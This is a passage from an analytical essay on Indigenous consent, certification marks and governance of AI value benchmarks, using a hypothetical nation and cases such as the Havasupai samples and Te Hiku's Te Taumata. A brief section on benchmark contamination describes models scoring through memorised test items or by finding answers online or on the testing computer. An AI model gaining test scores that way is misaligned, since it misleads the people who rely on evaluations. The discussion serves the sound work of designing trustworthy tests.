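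| Private | No control. | A member tries the questions at home. |

Lai points out that a right to be consulted about knowledge already in the public domain comes close to ownership. But that right was only a recommendation, and New Zealand's trade mark law offers less. The NZ Herald reports that in a case about a certification mark for mānuka honey, an official acknowledged the "critical importance" of Māori intellectual property rights but concluded that they did not outweigh the "clear provisions" of the Trade Marks Act.

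Some Māori organisations claim full ownership. In *Te Mana Whakamahi Mō Ngā Toi Māori*, the Māori art organisation Toi Iho cites the Mataatua Declaration in asserting "exclusive ownership" of cultural and intellectual property. But Brown and colleagues prefer stewardship to ownership. Stewards can demand that others treat knowledge with care, but stewardship does not by itself give them an owner's right to exclude everyone else.

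Free speech is another problem for a sole certifier. A critic who writes that "this model gets the Sorrel River Nation badly wrong" is also making a claim about how well the model matches the Nation's values. If only the Nation could make such claims, critics of the company would need the Nation's permission. In the United States, the First Amendment protects criticism of a product but not false advertising. The Waitangi Tribunal was readier to limit speech, and thought that community standards could outweigh free expression where a public use of Māori culture was offensive. But it left room for social commentary that may "challenge our sensitivities", and an accurate report of a bad score is surely less offensive than such commentary.

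A sole certifier could also silence the Nation's own members. Lai criticises the Wai 262 report for dealing only with disputes between Māori and outsiders, as though Māori could not misuse Māori culture. She cites the art historian Rangihiroa Panoho, who argued that a selective focus on "classic" Māori art silences the contemporary side of the culture. A council could do the same with values if it certified only models that repeat what elders said fifty years ago.

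Defenders can reply that their case rests on self-determination rather than property law. Outsiders have misdescribed Indigenous Peoples for centuries, and a people that governs itself should have a say in how others describe it. This is a good argument for letting the Nation see a finding before publication, publish a response alongside it and have mistakes corrected. It is a much weaker argument for suppressing a true finding, particularly if the people who want to publish it are members of the Nation.

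The better reply is protection from false endorsement. A shoe company may not announce that a footballer recommends its boots, even though he does not own the fact that he takes a size 11. The Nation's control over endorsements does not depend on who owns any data, so it applies even to a student who used only published books or a company that never ran a test. Critics remain free to judge the model, provided they don't claim to speak for the Nation. A rival company could publish the model's bad score, but could not announce that the Sorrel River Nation had condemned the model.

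This gives the Nation the sole right to certify in its own name. The university could still certify that a model met the university's standard, as long as it made clear that the standard was its own. A company that advertises a match without mentioning approval is a difficult case, because many customers will assume that the Nation approved. It should need either the Nation's agreement or a prominent notice that the Nation has not endorsed the model. A researcher who publishes the same finding along with her methods is less of a problem, since readers can see whose finding it is and how she reached it.

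### Marks and laws that protect claims of origin

Communities and governments already control some commercial uses of a people's name, mostly on art. The Māori mark Toi Iho and the Inuit Igloo Tag are trade marks that approved artists or dealers may use. The US Indian Arts and Crafts Act of 1990 makes certain false claims illegal instead of using a mark.

| | Who owns it | What it certifies | What happens to people who misuse it |
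|---|---|---|---|
| Toi Iho | A Māori charitable trust, set up in 2013 | A person of Māori descent made the work, and it is of high quality. | The owner can sue under trade mark law. |
| Igloo Tag | The Inuit Art Foundation, since 2017 | A Canadian Inuit artist made the work by hand. | Dealers can lose their licence. |
| 1990 Act | Nobody, as it is a federal law | Nothing, but sellers may not falsely suggest that an item is Indian-made. | For a first offence, individuals face up to $250,000 in fines, five years in prison or both. Businesses face fines of up to $1 million. |

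Toi Iho comes closest to judging values. According to its *Register*, senior artists assess examples of an applicant's work for design, technique, originality and Māori cultural context, which includes whether the work upholds tikanga (Māori custom). A panel of Sorrel River members could judge a model's answers in a similar way. But a company can change a model overnight without renaming it, whereas a carving stays as the assessors saw it. Toi Iho asks for four examples, which would also reveal very little about a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

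Māori artists do not need the Toi Iho mark. Creative New Zealand (2009), the arts agency that had managed the mark, observed when it stopped investing in it that many more Māori artists were succeeding without it. Those artists could still truthfully call their work Māori. Similarly, a group of Sorrel River members could publish their own assessment of a model without the Nation's seal. The seal would also need publicity. Caslon Analytics (2006) compared Toi Iho to the Woolmark, whose value has depended on consumers recognising it and on effective policing.

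The Igloo Tag shows what that policing can involve. Under the Inuit Art Foundation's *Igloo Tag Policies*, the foundation may ask dealers for samples of their tags and visit their premises with a day's notice. Dealers have ten business days to fix any fault. Before tagging an untagged work that they did not buy directly from the artist, they must record what they know about its previous owners. They lose the right to use the mark if the foundation finds problems with these records three times. This works because a carving's origin can be traced through records, whereas an inspector who wanted to check a claim about a model's values would have to run the test again.

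The foundation also forbids dealers to use the mark in ways "malicious or harmful" to the foundation or to Inuit art. That is reasonable for dealers, but if the Nation put the same condition on researchers who used its test, they might hesitate to publish a bad result.

The 1990 Act protects artists against false claims even if they have never joined a scheme. The Indian Arts and Crafts Board (2019), a federal agency, evaluates complaints and refers valid ones to law enforcement. But the Act is concerned with who made an object. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *The Indian Arts and Crafts Act of 1990*, sellers may call jewellery "Navajo" if it was made by a member of the tribe or an artisan the tribe has certified. The Navajo Nation does not have to approve of the jewellery itself. If a similar law covered AI, a company might be able to sell a "Sorrel River model" after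 getting a single member of that Nation to build it.

The Act covers only art and craft products sold in the United States. It also protects only members of tribes that the federal or a state government recognises, and artisans whom a tribe has certified. A law built the same way would give little help to a people like the Khmer Krom, whose government denies that they are Indigenous.

Both marks began under government bodies, which did not always serve the artists well. Canada's federal government created the Igloo Tag in 1958, and for decades it was available only through large distributors such as co-operatives and the Hudson's Bay Company. Nunatsiaq News' *Inuk art dealer wins right to wield igloo stamp* reports that the first Inuk to receive a licence got it only after the Inuit Art Foundation had taken over the tag. According to Toi Iho's *About us*, supporters of that mark objected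 when Creative New Zealand dropped it, saying it "did not belong to the Crown". They eventually took responsibility for it, but the agency offered them no funding. A nation that let a company or a government institute own the seal for AI models could also have to fight for control of a mark that carries its name.

Community ownership does not guarantee that a mark will be available. According to the Inuit Art Foundation's *Igloo Tag Trademark*, the programme is under formal review and the foundation is not accepting new licence requests. Artists can still sell untagged carvings during the review. But if the Sorrel River Nation held the sole right to make claims about how well a model matched its values, a similar pause would prevent even its own members from publishing evidence that the model got those values wrong.

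## Who may consent and speak for a community

If only the Sorrel River Nation may endorse a model in its name, someone has to establish what the Nation has agreed to. Its council could approve a test that most members dislike, or 200 members could answer a survey that the council had turned down. A university cannot substitute the council's approval for the members' consent, or the reverse, because the two protect different things.

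### Individual and collective consent

A member who fills in the survey decides about her own time, privacy and opinions. The Nation's free, prior and informed consent covers its name and shared knowledge. She cannot consent alone to the use of a story that belongs to several families. DNA research raises a similar problem, because a person who gives DNA also reveals something about her relatives. The council cannot require a member to answer the survey.

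Tribal research codes in the United States often require both the tribe's approval and each participant's consent. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Tom compared the research rules of Arizona's tribes and reprinted several. The Navajo code requires a permit from the Nation's review board and written consent from each participant. The code of the Colorado River Indian Tribes lets individuals leave a study at any time, even if the tribes have approved it.

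Collective consent can work even for a survey that tries to reach everyone. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples credits Colombia and Brazil with building free, prior and informed consent into recent censuses. But agreeing to a count does not settle what happens to the data later, and the Mechanism also reports that Indigenous Peoples in Colombia came to mistrust what institutions and third parties did with census data and other records.

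If the council refuses and 200 members still want to answer, the university could survey them as individuals, provided no tribal law forbids it. It would then have to present the results as the views of 200 individuals.

### Consent at each stage of a benchmark

A value benchmark passes through six stages, and the Nation could reasonably agree to one and refuse the next. Withdrawing consent achieves less at each later stage, because more people have copies of the material.

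| Stage | What the Nation agrees to | What withdrawal can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing to test | A test in the Nation's name, with a stated purpose and funder | The team can drop the plan before any data exist. |
| Writing questions | The use of particular knowledge in the questions | The team can delete a question, though its writers will remember what they learned. |
| Collecting answers | Whom the team asks, in which languages, and where it keeps the replies | The team can delete the replies or give them back. |
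| Running models | Which models receive the questions, and on whose computers | The team can stop testing, but a company may keep questions it has already received. |
| Publishing scores | What the team reports, and in how much detail | The Nation can have errors corrected or disown the report, but readers keep their copies. |
| Reuse and training | Each new purpose | The team can refuse further requests, and a company can stop offering a model it trained on the answers. |

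A member's withdrawal has a much smaller effect than the Nation's. Of the 200 members who answered the question about the winter story, 90 chose option C. If one of those 90 withdrew, the share would fall from 45.0% to 44.7%. The team could remove her reply only if it had kept a record of which reply was hers. Deleting all the names protects members from exposure, but it also means they can no longer withdraw their replies, so the team should tell them when it will delete the names.

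At the fourth stage, the Nation's control over the questions depends largely on whose computers the team uses. If the team downloads a model and runs it on a university machine, the questions can stay there. If it sends them to a company's chatbot, the company receives a copy, and the Nation has to rely on the company's promise to delete it. A council could therefore allow questions about hospitality to go to any model but restrict the winter story to models the team runs itself.

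Training is the hardest use to reverse. Deleting the file of answers does not change a model that has already been trained on them. The company could train a new version without the file, but if it had released the old model for download, it could not recall the copies. The Nation should therefore decide on training separately, even if it has already agreed to publish the scores.

### The Navajo Nation's research review board

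Tribes set up their own review bodies partly because university and hospital boards alone did not adequately protect Native people, as Around Him (2019) notes. The Navajo Nation, in the American Southwest, adopted its Human Research Code in October 1995 and revised it in April 2002, according to a summary from the National Academies. The Code created a board that has existed since March 1996.

Under the 1995 text, five bodies each appoint three of the board's 15 members. They are the Nation's president, two committees of its Council, a regional health board and the local office of the Indian Health Service, a US federal agency. The board reviews proposed research on people if it would take place on Navajo land or otherwise concern Navajo people as an identifiable group. A researcher needs the board's permit even if her university has already approved the study.

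It is less clear whether the board would review a value benchmark. The Code defines research as work in a medical or psychological discipline, and Tom could not tell from it whether social science counts. Becenti-Pigman's *Message from Chair* describes the board's role more broadly, as regulating "all research within the boundaries" of the Nation. A survey of values on Navajo land would therefore probably need a permit. But a test that a team abroad wrote from published books might have no human subjects as the Code defines them, and the board would have little power over that team.

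The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board's *Procedural Guidelines for Principal Investigators* divides a study into twelve phases. A researcher first gets resolutions of support from the places where she wants to work, such as schools, clinics and chapters (the Nation's local governments). She also needs a letter from a tribal programme. She then has ten minutes to summarise her plan to the board, which questions her and then decides in private. A permit lasts one year, and she reports every quarter.

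When the researcher has preliminary findings, she takes them to the board and then to a work session with the tribal programme, whose staff can add their own interpretations. Such a session would be useful for a benchmark because staff might point out, for example, that members who chose "only if the council agrees" had assumed the family had already said yes. The researcher later transfers the data to the Nation and presents the results to everyone who supported the study.

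The board controls publication. An author submits the full manuscript, and the members have a month to read it and comment. After the author revises it, at least five members besides the chair must vote to approve it. Conference abstracts need approval too, and the board recommends presenting the results locally first.

Such control is common. Tom found that nine of Arizona's 22 federally recognised tribes had written research rules, and that seven of them required approval before publication. The National Congress of American Indians (NCAI), which represents tribal governments nationwide, advises researchers to get a nation's approval before publishing results or "even any information" about a project (NCAI Policy Research Center, *FAQs Partnering with Tribal Nations on Research*, 2021).

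A researcher has few options if the board rejects her paper. Under the 1995 Code, an applicant who is denied a permit can ask the board to reconsider if she has new information, circumstances have changed or the board broke its own procedures. The Code provides no similar route for a rejected manuscript. A board could therefore block publication of an accurate but embarrassing score, as supporters of open measurement warn.

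The board has modest powers against someone who ignores it. It can ask the Nation's courts for an injunction, damages and a penalty of up to $5,000, and applicants must accept those courts' jurisdiction in advance. These measures matter to a researcher who hopes to return, but the fine is negligible for an AI company.

A board that took a month to review each manuscript would also fall behind, because companies release new models every few months. It could instead approve the method and the form of the report once, and review the test again only if its questions or purpose changed.

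A nation of 4,000 might struggle to run such a board. Tom concluded that three people could be enough for a small community's board, after first believing that every tribe should have a board of at least five. Tom also concluded that a tribe without a board could sign a contract with each researcher. Nations can share a body. The Inter Tribal Council of Arizona was developing a review process for tribes that had none. *Community-engaged artificial intelligence* describes a project to build AI models of air ambulance use in Alaska, which is creating a new body within the Alaska Tribal Health System.

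### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai live in the Grand Canyon and had about 650 registered members in 2010. In 1989 some of them asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was increasing in their community. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, according to *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* reports that in May 1990 the tribal council authorised a study of whether diabetes among the Havasupai had a genetic link. The consent form described a much broader study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders".

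The two accounts differ on how many people took part and what they signed. *Perspective* reports that about 400 members gave samples and all signed the form. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* counts about 100 people in 1990 and about 130 over the next few years, and reports that the researchers did not seek written informed consent. Both say members thought they were helping to fight diabetes.

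The researchers did not find the link. They and others then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration, and the migration research contradicted the Havasupai's account of where they came from. Carletta Tilousi, a tribe member who had given blood, learned of these uses at a dissertation presentation in 2003.

The tribe and a group of its members sued. A trial court ruled against them because they had not complied with a state law on notifying public bodies of claims, but the Arizona Court of Appeals (2008) reversed the ruling. The university's governing board settled in April 2010. The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced an apology, the return of the blood to the tribe, and payments totaling $700,000 to 41 individual plaintiffs. The regents also promised scholarships and help seeking money for a clinic and a high school.

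According to Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010), Markow maintained that she had permission for wider genetic studies. The parties settled, so no court decided whether she was right. Mello and Wolf note in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (2010) that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent to storing samples and using them in future research.

The case does show that the two kinds of consent can differ in scope. The council had authorised research on diabetes, while the form could cover almost any illness. If a project needs both, it should stay within the narrower permission. Otherwise a researcher could use a council's approval to gain people's trust and then rely on the wording of a form to do something the council never considered.

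Removing the donors' names from the samples would not have prevented the harm, because a claim about where the Havasupai came from concerns every member, including those who never gave blood. US research rules largely do not cover this kind of harm to a group. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that federal regulators do not apply the rules on human subjects once researchers have cut the link between data and individuals, even if the data still carry the group's name.

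The same thing could happen to the Sorrel River answers. Members might sign a form about "research on AI and culture" when the council had agreed only to a test, and a company might then offer to buy the answers to train a chatbot that imitates a member of the Nation. The form might allow the sale. Under the NCAI Policy Research Center's advice, the university would need the Nation's approval again, because training the chatbot is a new project. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a systematic review of 38 guidelines, found that some were looser and suggested broad consent for "future research", which can leave researchers to decide what that includes.

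The university could return blood more completely than data. It returned the samples to the Havasupai, although the published papers remained. If it returned a file of survey answers, other people could still have copies. The agreement with the Sorrel River Nation should therefore require a list of everyone who receives the file.

### The proposal to change US research rules

The Common Rule is the main set of US rules on research with people. It requires review boards and informed consent, and it changed little from 1991 until a major revision in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It is uncertain how far the rule applies to AI tests. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, considered when collecting data to validate an AI system counts as research under the rule.

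In *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research* (2025), Chapman and colleagues argued that regulators should reconsider three aspects of the Common Rule to protect groups, including how review boards weigh a study's risks against its benefits. In *Common Rule Revisions to Govern Machine Learning on Indigenous Data* (2025), Halmai, Carroll and colleagues agreed and applied the argument to health research with Indigenous Peoples. They warned that machine learning could circumvent a people's self-determination unless the rule gives more consideration to collective harms.

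A developer could buy health or survey records with the names removed and use them to train a model to predict what Sorrel River members do or believe, without asking the members or their council. This need not break any promise to an individual, and a review board that considered only risks to identifiable people might not object.

The proposal is a scholarly commentary on health research and does not bind any agency. Even a revised Common Rule would mainly affect research that the federal government conducts or funds, so it would not usually cover a company that tested its own model with its own money. Requiring a board to weigh harm to the Nation is also weaker than requiring the Nation's consent, because the board could still approve the study.

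A rule at Arizona's public universities already goes further in one respect, because it can apply to projects that are not "human research". The University of Arizona tells its researchers that they may need to consult a Native nation and obtain its approval for such projects. This could cover a benchmark that a student builds entirely from published interviews. The requirement comes from a policy of the Arizona Board of Regents, which the Havasupai sued.

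### Rival authorities

A university that asks a people for consent may get conflicting answers. The Sorrel River council, for example, might approve the test while the families who keep the winter stories refuse. Some tribes have adopted written rules for this kind of conflict. The Hualapai Tribe requires approval from both its Tribal Council and the director of its cultural department, who is advised by a team of elders. The Colorado River Indian Tribes, a single government for four peoples, reserve four of the seven seats on their review board for members who know those peoples well.

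Requiring two approvals protects the more cautious side, since either side can stop the project. It can also hold up harmless questions while the two sides dispute sacred ones. The Nation could avoid some of these deadlocks by letting families decide about their stories and the council decide about everything else.

Authorities can also overlap without conflicting. Diné College, the Navajo Nation's tribal college, has its own review board, which considers risks to traditional Navajo beliefs as well as physical and psychological risks. A researcher there may have to satisfy both that board and the Navajo Nation's.

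A dispute over who leads the whole people is harder, because an outsider cannot settle it. A university should not choose a body just because it agrees. If the university goes ahead with one body's agreement, it should name that body in its report and not claim the consent of the whole people.

### Elders, young people and the average

Members of a community may disagree even when nobody disputes their council's authority. Suppose the benchmark asks whether the Nation's school may teach the language with an AI copy of a dead elder's voice. If 90% of the younger half of the members answer yes and 10% of the older half do, the average for the Nation is 50%, so a model that answers yes half the time scores a perfect 100 under the university's rule.

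That model matches neither the younger half nor the older half. For the younger members, the smaller of the two "yes" figures is 50 and the smaller of the two "no" figures is 10, so the score is 60. The score for the older members is also 60. The table compares this model with one that answers yes 90% of the time.

| | Members who answer yes | Score of a model that answers yes 50% of the time | Score of a model that answers yes 90% of the time |
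|---|---|---|---|
| Younger half | 90% | 60 | 100 |
| Older half | 10% | 60 | 20 |
| Whole Nation | 50% | 100 | 60 |

Publishing a score for each half would show developers the problem but not how to solve it. No model that answers yes at a fixed rate can score above 60 with both halves. If the team ranked models by the lower of their two scores, the model that answers yes half the time would still come first. A teacher who asked that model once would get one side's answer at random.

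A more useful model would tell the teacher that members disagree, mostly by age, and advise her to ask the elder's family. The multiple-choice test gives no credit for that reply. The team could add a question that credits it, provided both age groups agree that the question describes their disagreement fairly.

The average also depends on whom the team reaches. If 150 of the 200 respondents came from the younger half, the team would record 70% yes for the Nation, even though no member's opinion had changed. Whoever approves the sampling plan therefore helps decide the Nation's answer. Custom may leave such matters to elders, so the team could also record who members believe has the right to decide.

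### Women, minorities and members in cities

A survey can also exclude people without the council intending it. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls for Indigenous women to participate fully at every step, from generating data to interpreting and sharing it. It cites the Philippines' human rights commission, which found that Indigenous women often have less schooling and lower literacy, and that this can keep them out of data collection. The answers to an online questionnaire could therefore come mostly from men but be attributed to the whole people. Interviewing people in the local language and including women on the panel that interprets the results would help.

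Small groups also present a statistical problem. If a clan makes up 5% of the Nation, a representative sample of 200 would include only ten of its members, and one person's answer would move the clan's result by ten percentage points. The team could interview more members, but the whole clan has only about 200 people, who might recognise one another in detailed results. The clan should therefore have a say in whether the team publishes the clan's results separately.

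Often, most of a community's members live elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues report that about 78% of people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native live off tribal lands, and about 60% live mainly in cities. Some tribes have extended their research codes to cover citizens who take part in studies elsewhere, especially if the study concerns their tribal affiliation. Such a code is difficult to enforce when a researcher recruits people in a distant city and never contacts their nation.

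This has already caused conflict over *All of Us*, a national health research programme that planned to enrol Native Americans. *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples* describes concerns that tribal leaders and others raised about recruitment, control of the data and later uses. The NCAI called for restrictions on data associated with tribal nations until those nations had oversight. Such restrictions would protect the nations' collective interests but could delay research that individuals had freely chosen to join.

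Urban organisations can help reach these members. *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms* (Baysa, Lopez and Fred, *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, November 2026) describes the Tucson Indian Center, which has served the Native community in Tucson, Arizona, since 1963. It offers health care, job training and emergency housing help. For years, nearly all the data it collected, including intake forms and satisfaction surveys, answered "someone else's questions". The centre is now changing how it governs data, using a model based on Indigenous values.

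A centre like this knows what its clients need, and could help design a survey or refuse to host one. But an urban community can include citizens of many nations, and running a clinic for them does not authorise the centre to consent for any nation. For a Sorrel River benchmark, the Nation would have to approve the use of its name. The centre could help the team find members in the city and check that the questions made sense to them.

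### Peoples without state recognition

Some peoples have no council that the state recognises. Carroll and colleagues note that in the United States, federally recognised tribes have the strongest legal position to assert authority over their data, which leaves other peoples with less protection. If a university accepted consent only from recognised governments, a state could remove a people's say over a benchmark by denying that the people exists.

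The UN Expert Mechanism recommends respecting people's decisions to identify as Indigenous, but that does not settle who can consent on their behalf. A researcher could look for evidence that members have authorised a body, such as records of open meetings or the election of an assembly, even one the state ignores. Where rival groups exist, she should contact more than one, because a small association with a good website might otherwise end up speaking for a much larger community.

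Asking publicly can endanger people if the state punishes them for claiming an Indigenous identity. If no community body can safely consent, a researcher can still report a model's factual errors about the people, without collecting members' values or claiming to have anyone's approval.

### The charge of elite capture

Elite capture happens when a few powerful members take control of a decision that is supposed to belong to everyone. Critics of collective consent can argue that it invites elite capture. A council could choose respondents who agree with it, approve a test from a company that hires councillors' relatives, or block a score that reveals dissent. Outsiders would then mistake the leaders' opinions for the people's values, and trust them more than values a student had made up.

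One reply is that bypassing the council also gives power to a small elite, the researchers and companies who design the test, and members cannot vote them out. In the Havasupai case, outsiders misused the samples, and the lead plaintiff, Tilousi, was also a councilwoman. The case shows that a council's interests need not conflict with its members', but it offers little evidence of what a council would do with research that embarrassed it.

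Defenders can also point to institutions that divide power. On the original Navajo board, no single body appointed more than three of the 15 members. Tom recommended that tribal councils delegate research review to a separate department, committee or board. But Tom compared written rules, not how tribes applied them, so the thesis cannot show how well these arrangements prevent capture. Appointees from the same few families could still act together.

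The charge matters more when a council chooses respondents than when it decides what material to withhold. If a council wrongly keeps a sacred story out of a test, the loss is small and a later council can reverse the decision, but secretly picking the respondents can falsify the result. The Nation could reduce that risk by publishing the sampling plan, having an outside statistician draw the names, and requiring board members to declare any payments from AI companies.

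A refusal to publish needs special safeguards, because members cannot easily object to a finding they have not seen. These safeguards could require the council to give written reasons within a fixed time and let members appeal to a panel that the council did not appoint. The panel could release the scores while keeping restricted knowledge out of the report.

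## Whether a test held by the community can be trusted

A council that approves a benchmark also has to decide who keeps it. If the Sorrel River Nation holds the questions on its own server and runs every test itself, companies can't train on them and the winter story stays within the Nation. But anyone who doubts a score then has to take the Nation's word for it. A Māori broadcaster already keeps a test of AI models this way.

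### Te Taumata and FLEURS

The broadcaster, Te Hiku Media, is a charity that belongs to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). It has recorded interviews with native-speaking elders since the 1990s and wanted software to transcribe them. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a paper for the 2024 NeurIPS conference on AI, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues explain why they measured that software with their own benchmark, Te Taumata.

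The obvious alternative was FLEURS, a public test of speech recognition in about a hundred languages. Its sentences come from Wikipedia. Professional translators put them into each language, and speakers read them aloud. Duncan and colleagues marked the Māori part as they would mark a language student's work, and found faults of several kinds:

- **Content.** The sentences mention Māori people only four times, always about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.
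- **Vocabulary.** The translator described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, a word for things that are physically or emotionally heavy.
- **Grammar and spelling.** The text has mistakes typical of beginner and intermediate learners, and many misplaced macrons, the marks over long vowels.
- **Speech.** There seem to be only four speakers, two of whom pronounce Māori poorly, and they sometimes misread the text.

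The misreadings distort scores. Researchers grade speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the reference text. In a 15-word passage that Duncan and colleagues quote, the speaker misread five words, including *hiahia* (want) as *haehae* (slash). Software that transcribed this speaker perfectly would have an error rate of 33%, and software that ignored the speaker and guessed the written text would have 0%.

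Te Taumata is also larger and more varied. FLEURS repeats each of its Māori sentences about three times on average.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori part) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Unique sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Unique words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

Te Hiku divided its benchmark into sub-tests according to what the community wanted from the software. The most important, Native Sound, uses recordings of four speakers born before 1930 who learned Māori mostly without the influence of English at home. Te Hiku wants to restore that sound and treats it as a model for learners. Other sub-tests cover younger first-language speakers, people who learned Māori later, conversations that switch between Māori and English, and English in a New Zealand accent. One person transcribed each recording, and a senior language expert reviewed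 the transcript.

Te Hiku's current model has 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside an AI model), compared with 1,550 million for OpenAI's Whisper. The word error rate of Te Hiku's model on Te Taumata has fallen from 27% in the first version to 10% now.

### Better on one test and worse on the other

As the model improved on Native Sound, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues suggest this happened because FLEURS contains no speech of that kind. The recordings in Te Taumata are mostly interviews and conversations, in which people talk over each other and often answer in a word or two. The oldest speakers talk slowly and pause in the middle of a thought. FLEURS consists of long, formal sentences read from a page.

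A developer who looked only at FLEURS would have concluded that the project's models were getting worse, and might have returned to an older one that understood elders less well. This is strong evidence that a community should choose what a test measures. Similarly, a chatbot could get better at advising on the matters Sorrel River members care about even as its score on a national survey of values fell.

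The faults in FLEURS can't fully explain the model's decline on it, because the model also did slightly worse on two of Te Taumata's own sub-tests, for younger first-language speakers and for bilingual conversation. Te Hiku considered that loss acceptable because Native Sound was the community's priority. So the model had improved on one kind of speech partly by getting worse at another, and some of its decline on FLEURS may have been a real loss of skill.

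The model's scores could also have improved because it came to fit this particular benchmark. The benchmark's Māori recordings and much of the later training data came from Te Hiku's archive, and Te Hiku transcribed both. Duncan and colleagues do not say whether any of the 37 speakers also appear in the training data. If some do, part of the improvement could come from the model fitting those speakers' voices. Duncan and colleagues also use the benchmark to compare each new version with the previous one, sentence by sentence, so the developers can see which sentences went wrong. Over many versions, a model can come to fit its test better than it fits new recordings, even if nobody trains on the test.

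Duncan and colleagues give no margins of error and say that their paper has no experiments for which these would be suitable. But a comparison between models needs them. Native Sound has thousands of words but only four voices, the same number as the Māori part of FLEURS, so one speaker with an unusual accent could change the results. Duncan and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark favours the dialect of the far north and has more men than women in its bilingual part.

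The comparisons with other companies' models are from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking may have changed. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a report from the University of Waikato, describes newer models as highly proficient in Māori and treats this as a loss of control over the language as well as an achievement. Outside researchers also still test models in Māori by other means. *BYOL* (2026) used 1,000 question-answering items for Māori and Chichewa, a language of southern Africa, and had GPT-5-chat compare the models' answers. Te Hiku's experts could hear a mispronounced word or notice an English sentence structure, but it is unclear how reliably an AI judge would detect comparable faults in written Māori.

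Te Hiku has not released Te Taumata, so outsiders can't download the files. Duncan and colleagues write that they made it mainly for their own language community and want to protect its sovereignty. They add that people working on Māori speech recognition contact them to share tools and benchmarks, so outsiders can still ask for cooperation.

### No value benchmark under Indigenous control

As of December 2026, no Indigenous People appears to govern a published benchmark of its own values. The nearest efforts guide a discussion, as Mead's five tests do, and produce a judgement rather than a score. Waatea News' *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026) describes Karaitiana Taiuru's He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi, a framework that helps Māori organisations assess whether an AI system respects tikanga and leaves Māori in authority over their own knowledge. Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga,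 a Māori research centre, lists a project by Karamea Tina Tukukino to develop a values-based way of evaluating AI in Māori tertiary education.

Benchmarks that do produce scores lack community governance. Uzor and colleagues, for example, control the release of CAB-Igbo themselves. *LKValues* (2026) tests whether a model picks the statement that best upholds an intended Sri Lankan value. It draws on Sinhala questions aligned with government examinations, which reflect what a state wants its pupils to learn more than what any one people believes.

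Te Taumata is therefore the closest working example, but it tests speech rather than values. People who disagree about a transcript can replay the recording. No recording can settle a disagreement about the values of the Sorrel River Nation, and an expert who has lived there all her life may still be wrong about what her neighbours think. Te Taumata's success is good evidence that a community can notice what outsiders miss and build a better test with its own staff, but weak evidence that outsiders can rely on a secret test of values, where mistakes would be harder to prove.

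### What secrecy prevents

AI researchers who have no concern with sovereignty already commonly keep tests private, because public questions can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop using a coding test that OpenAI had published in 2024, because it was increasingly contaminated. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers wrote new questions to match a well-known public mathematics test, some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new set.

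Contamination is hard to detect afterwards. *CleanScore* (2026) compares a model's scores on a test's original questions with its scores on fresh versions of them, since a model that has memorised the originals should do better on them. In one experiment, a model had learned nearly a fifth of the questions leaked to it, yet it scored lower on the originals than on the fresh versions. A nation that published its test could not count on catching a company that had trained a model on it.

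However, privacy stops only one kind of leak. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways a model can get answers without having the ability a test is supposed to measure. The examples in this table apply these categories to the Sorrel River benchmark.

| Route | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A company trains on the questions and answers. | Keeping the test private |
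| Derivative | The team wrote questions from published interviews, and the model has read the interviews. | Writing questions from new conversations |
| Temporal | A question asks whether members would accept a mine, and the model has read news of their vote. | Asking about matters that are still undecided |
| Distributional | The model has learned from similar tests that "ask the council" is usually the best answer. | Rewriting questions in ways that should not affect the score, and testing again |
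| Acquired | The model finds the answers online, or on the testing computer, during the test. | Disconnecting the computer and reading the record of what the model did |

The derivative route is hard to judge in a test of values. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only if it lets the model reach its score without the claimed ability. If a model advises a visitor to ask permission first because it was trained on the Nation's research code, it has legitimately learned one of the Nation's values. A model that repeats one elder's interview may be unable to answer the next question. The team could distinguish these cases by asking about a new situation to which the same value applies.

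Angulo's team also had two outside coders check how 41 documents, including AI companies' releases and evaluation papers, dealt with these problems. None addressed all five routes. A community that reported on each route, even if only to say "unknown", would be more open about them than its critics in industry.

Secrecy also does not prevent a test from leaking into the training data of the organisation that holds it. Te Hiku can stop OpenAI from training on Te Taumata, but it relies solely on its own discipline to keep the recordings out of its own model's training data.

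Keeping a test secret stops outsiders from finding its mistakes. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test it had previously recommended, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Duncan and colleagues could list the faults in FLEURS because anyone can download it, but nobody can examine Te Taumata in the same way. Zahra and colleagues argue that people cannot audit a benchmark's cultural assumptions unless those assumptions are visible, and they want evaluators to disclose how they chose topics, judged answers and dealt with contamination.

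Members of the community need this openness as much as outsiders do. If only three council employees have seen the Sorrel River questions, a young member who suspects the test reflects her grandparents' opinions cannot check.

### Checking a test without publishing it

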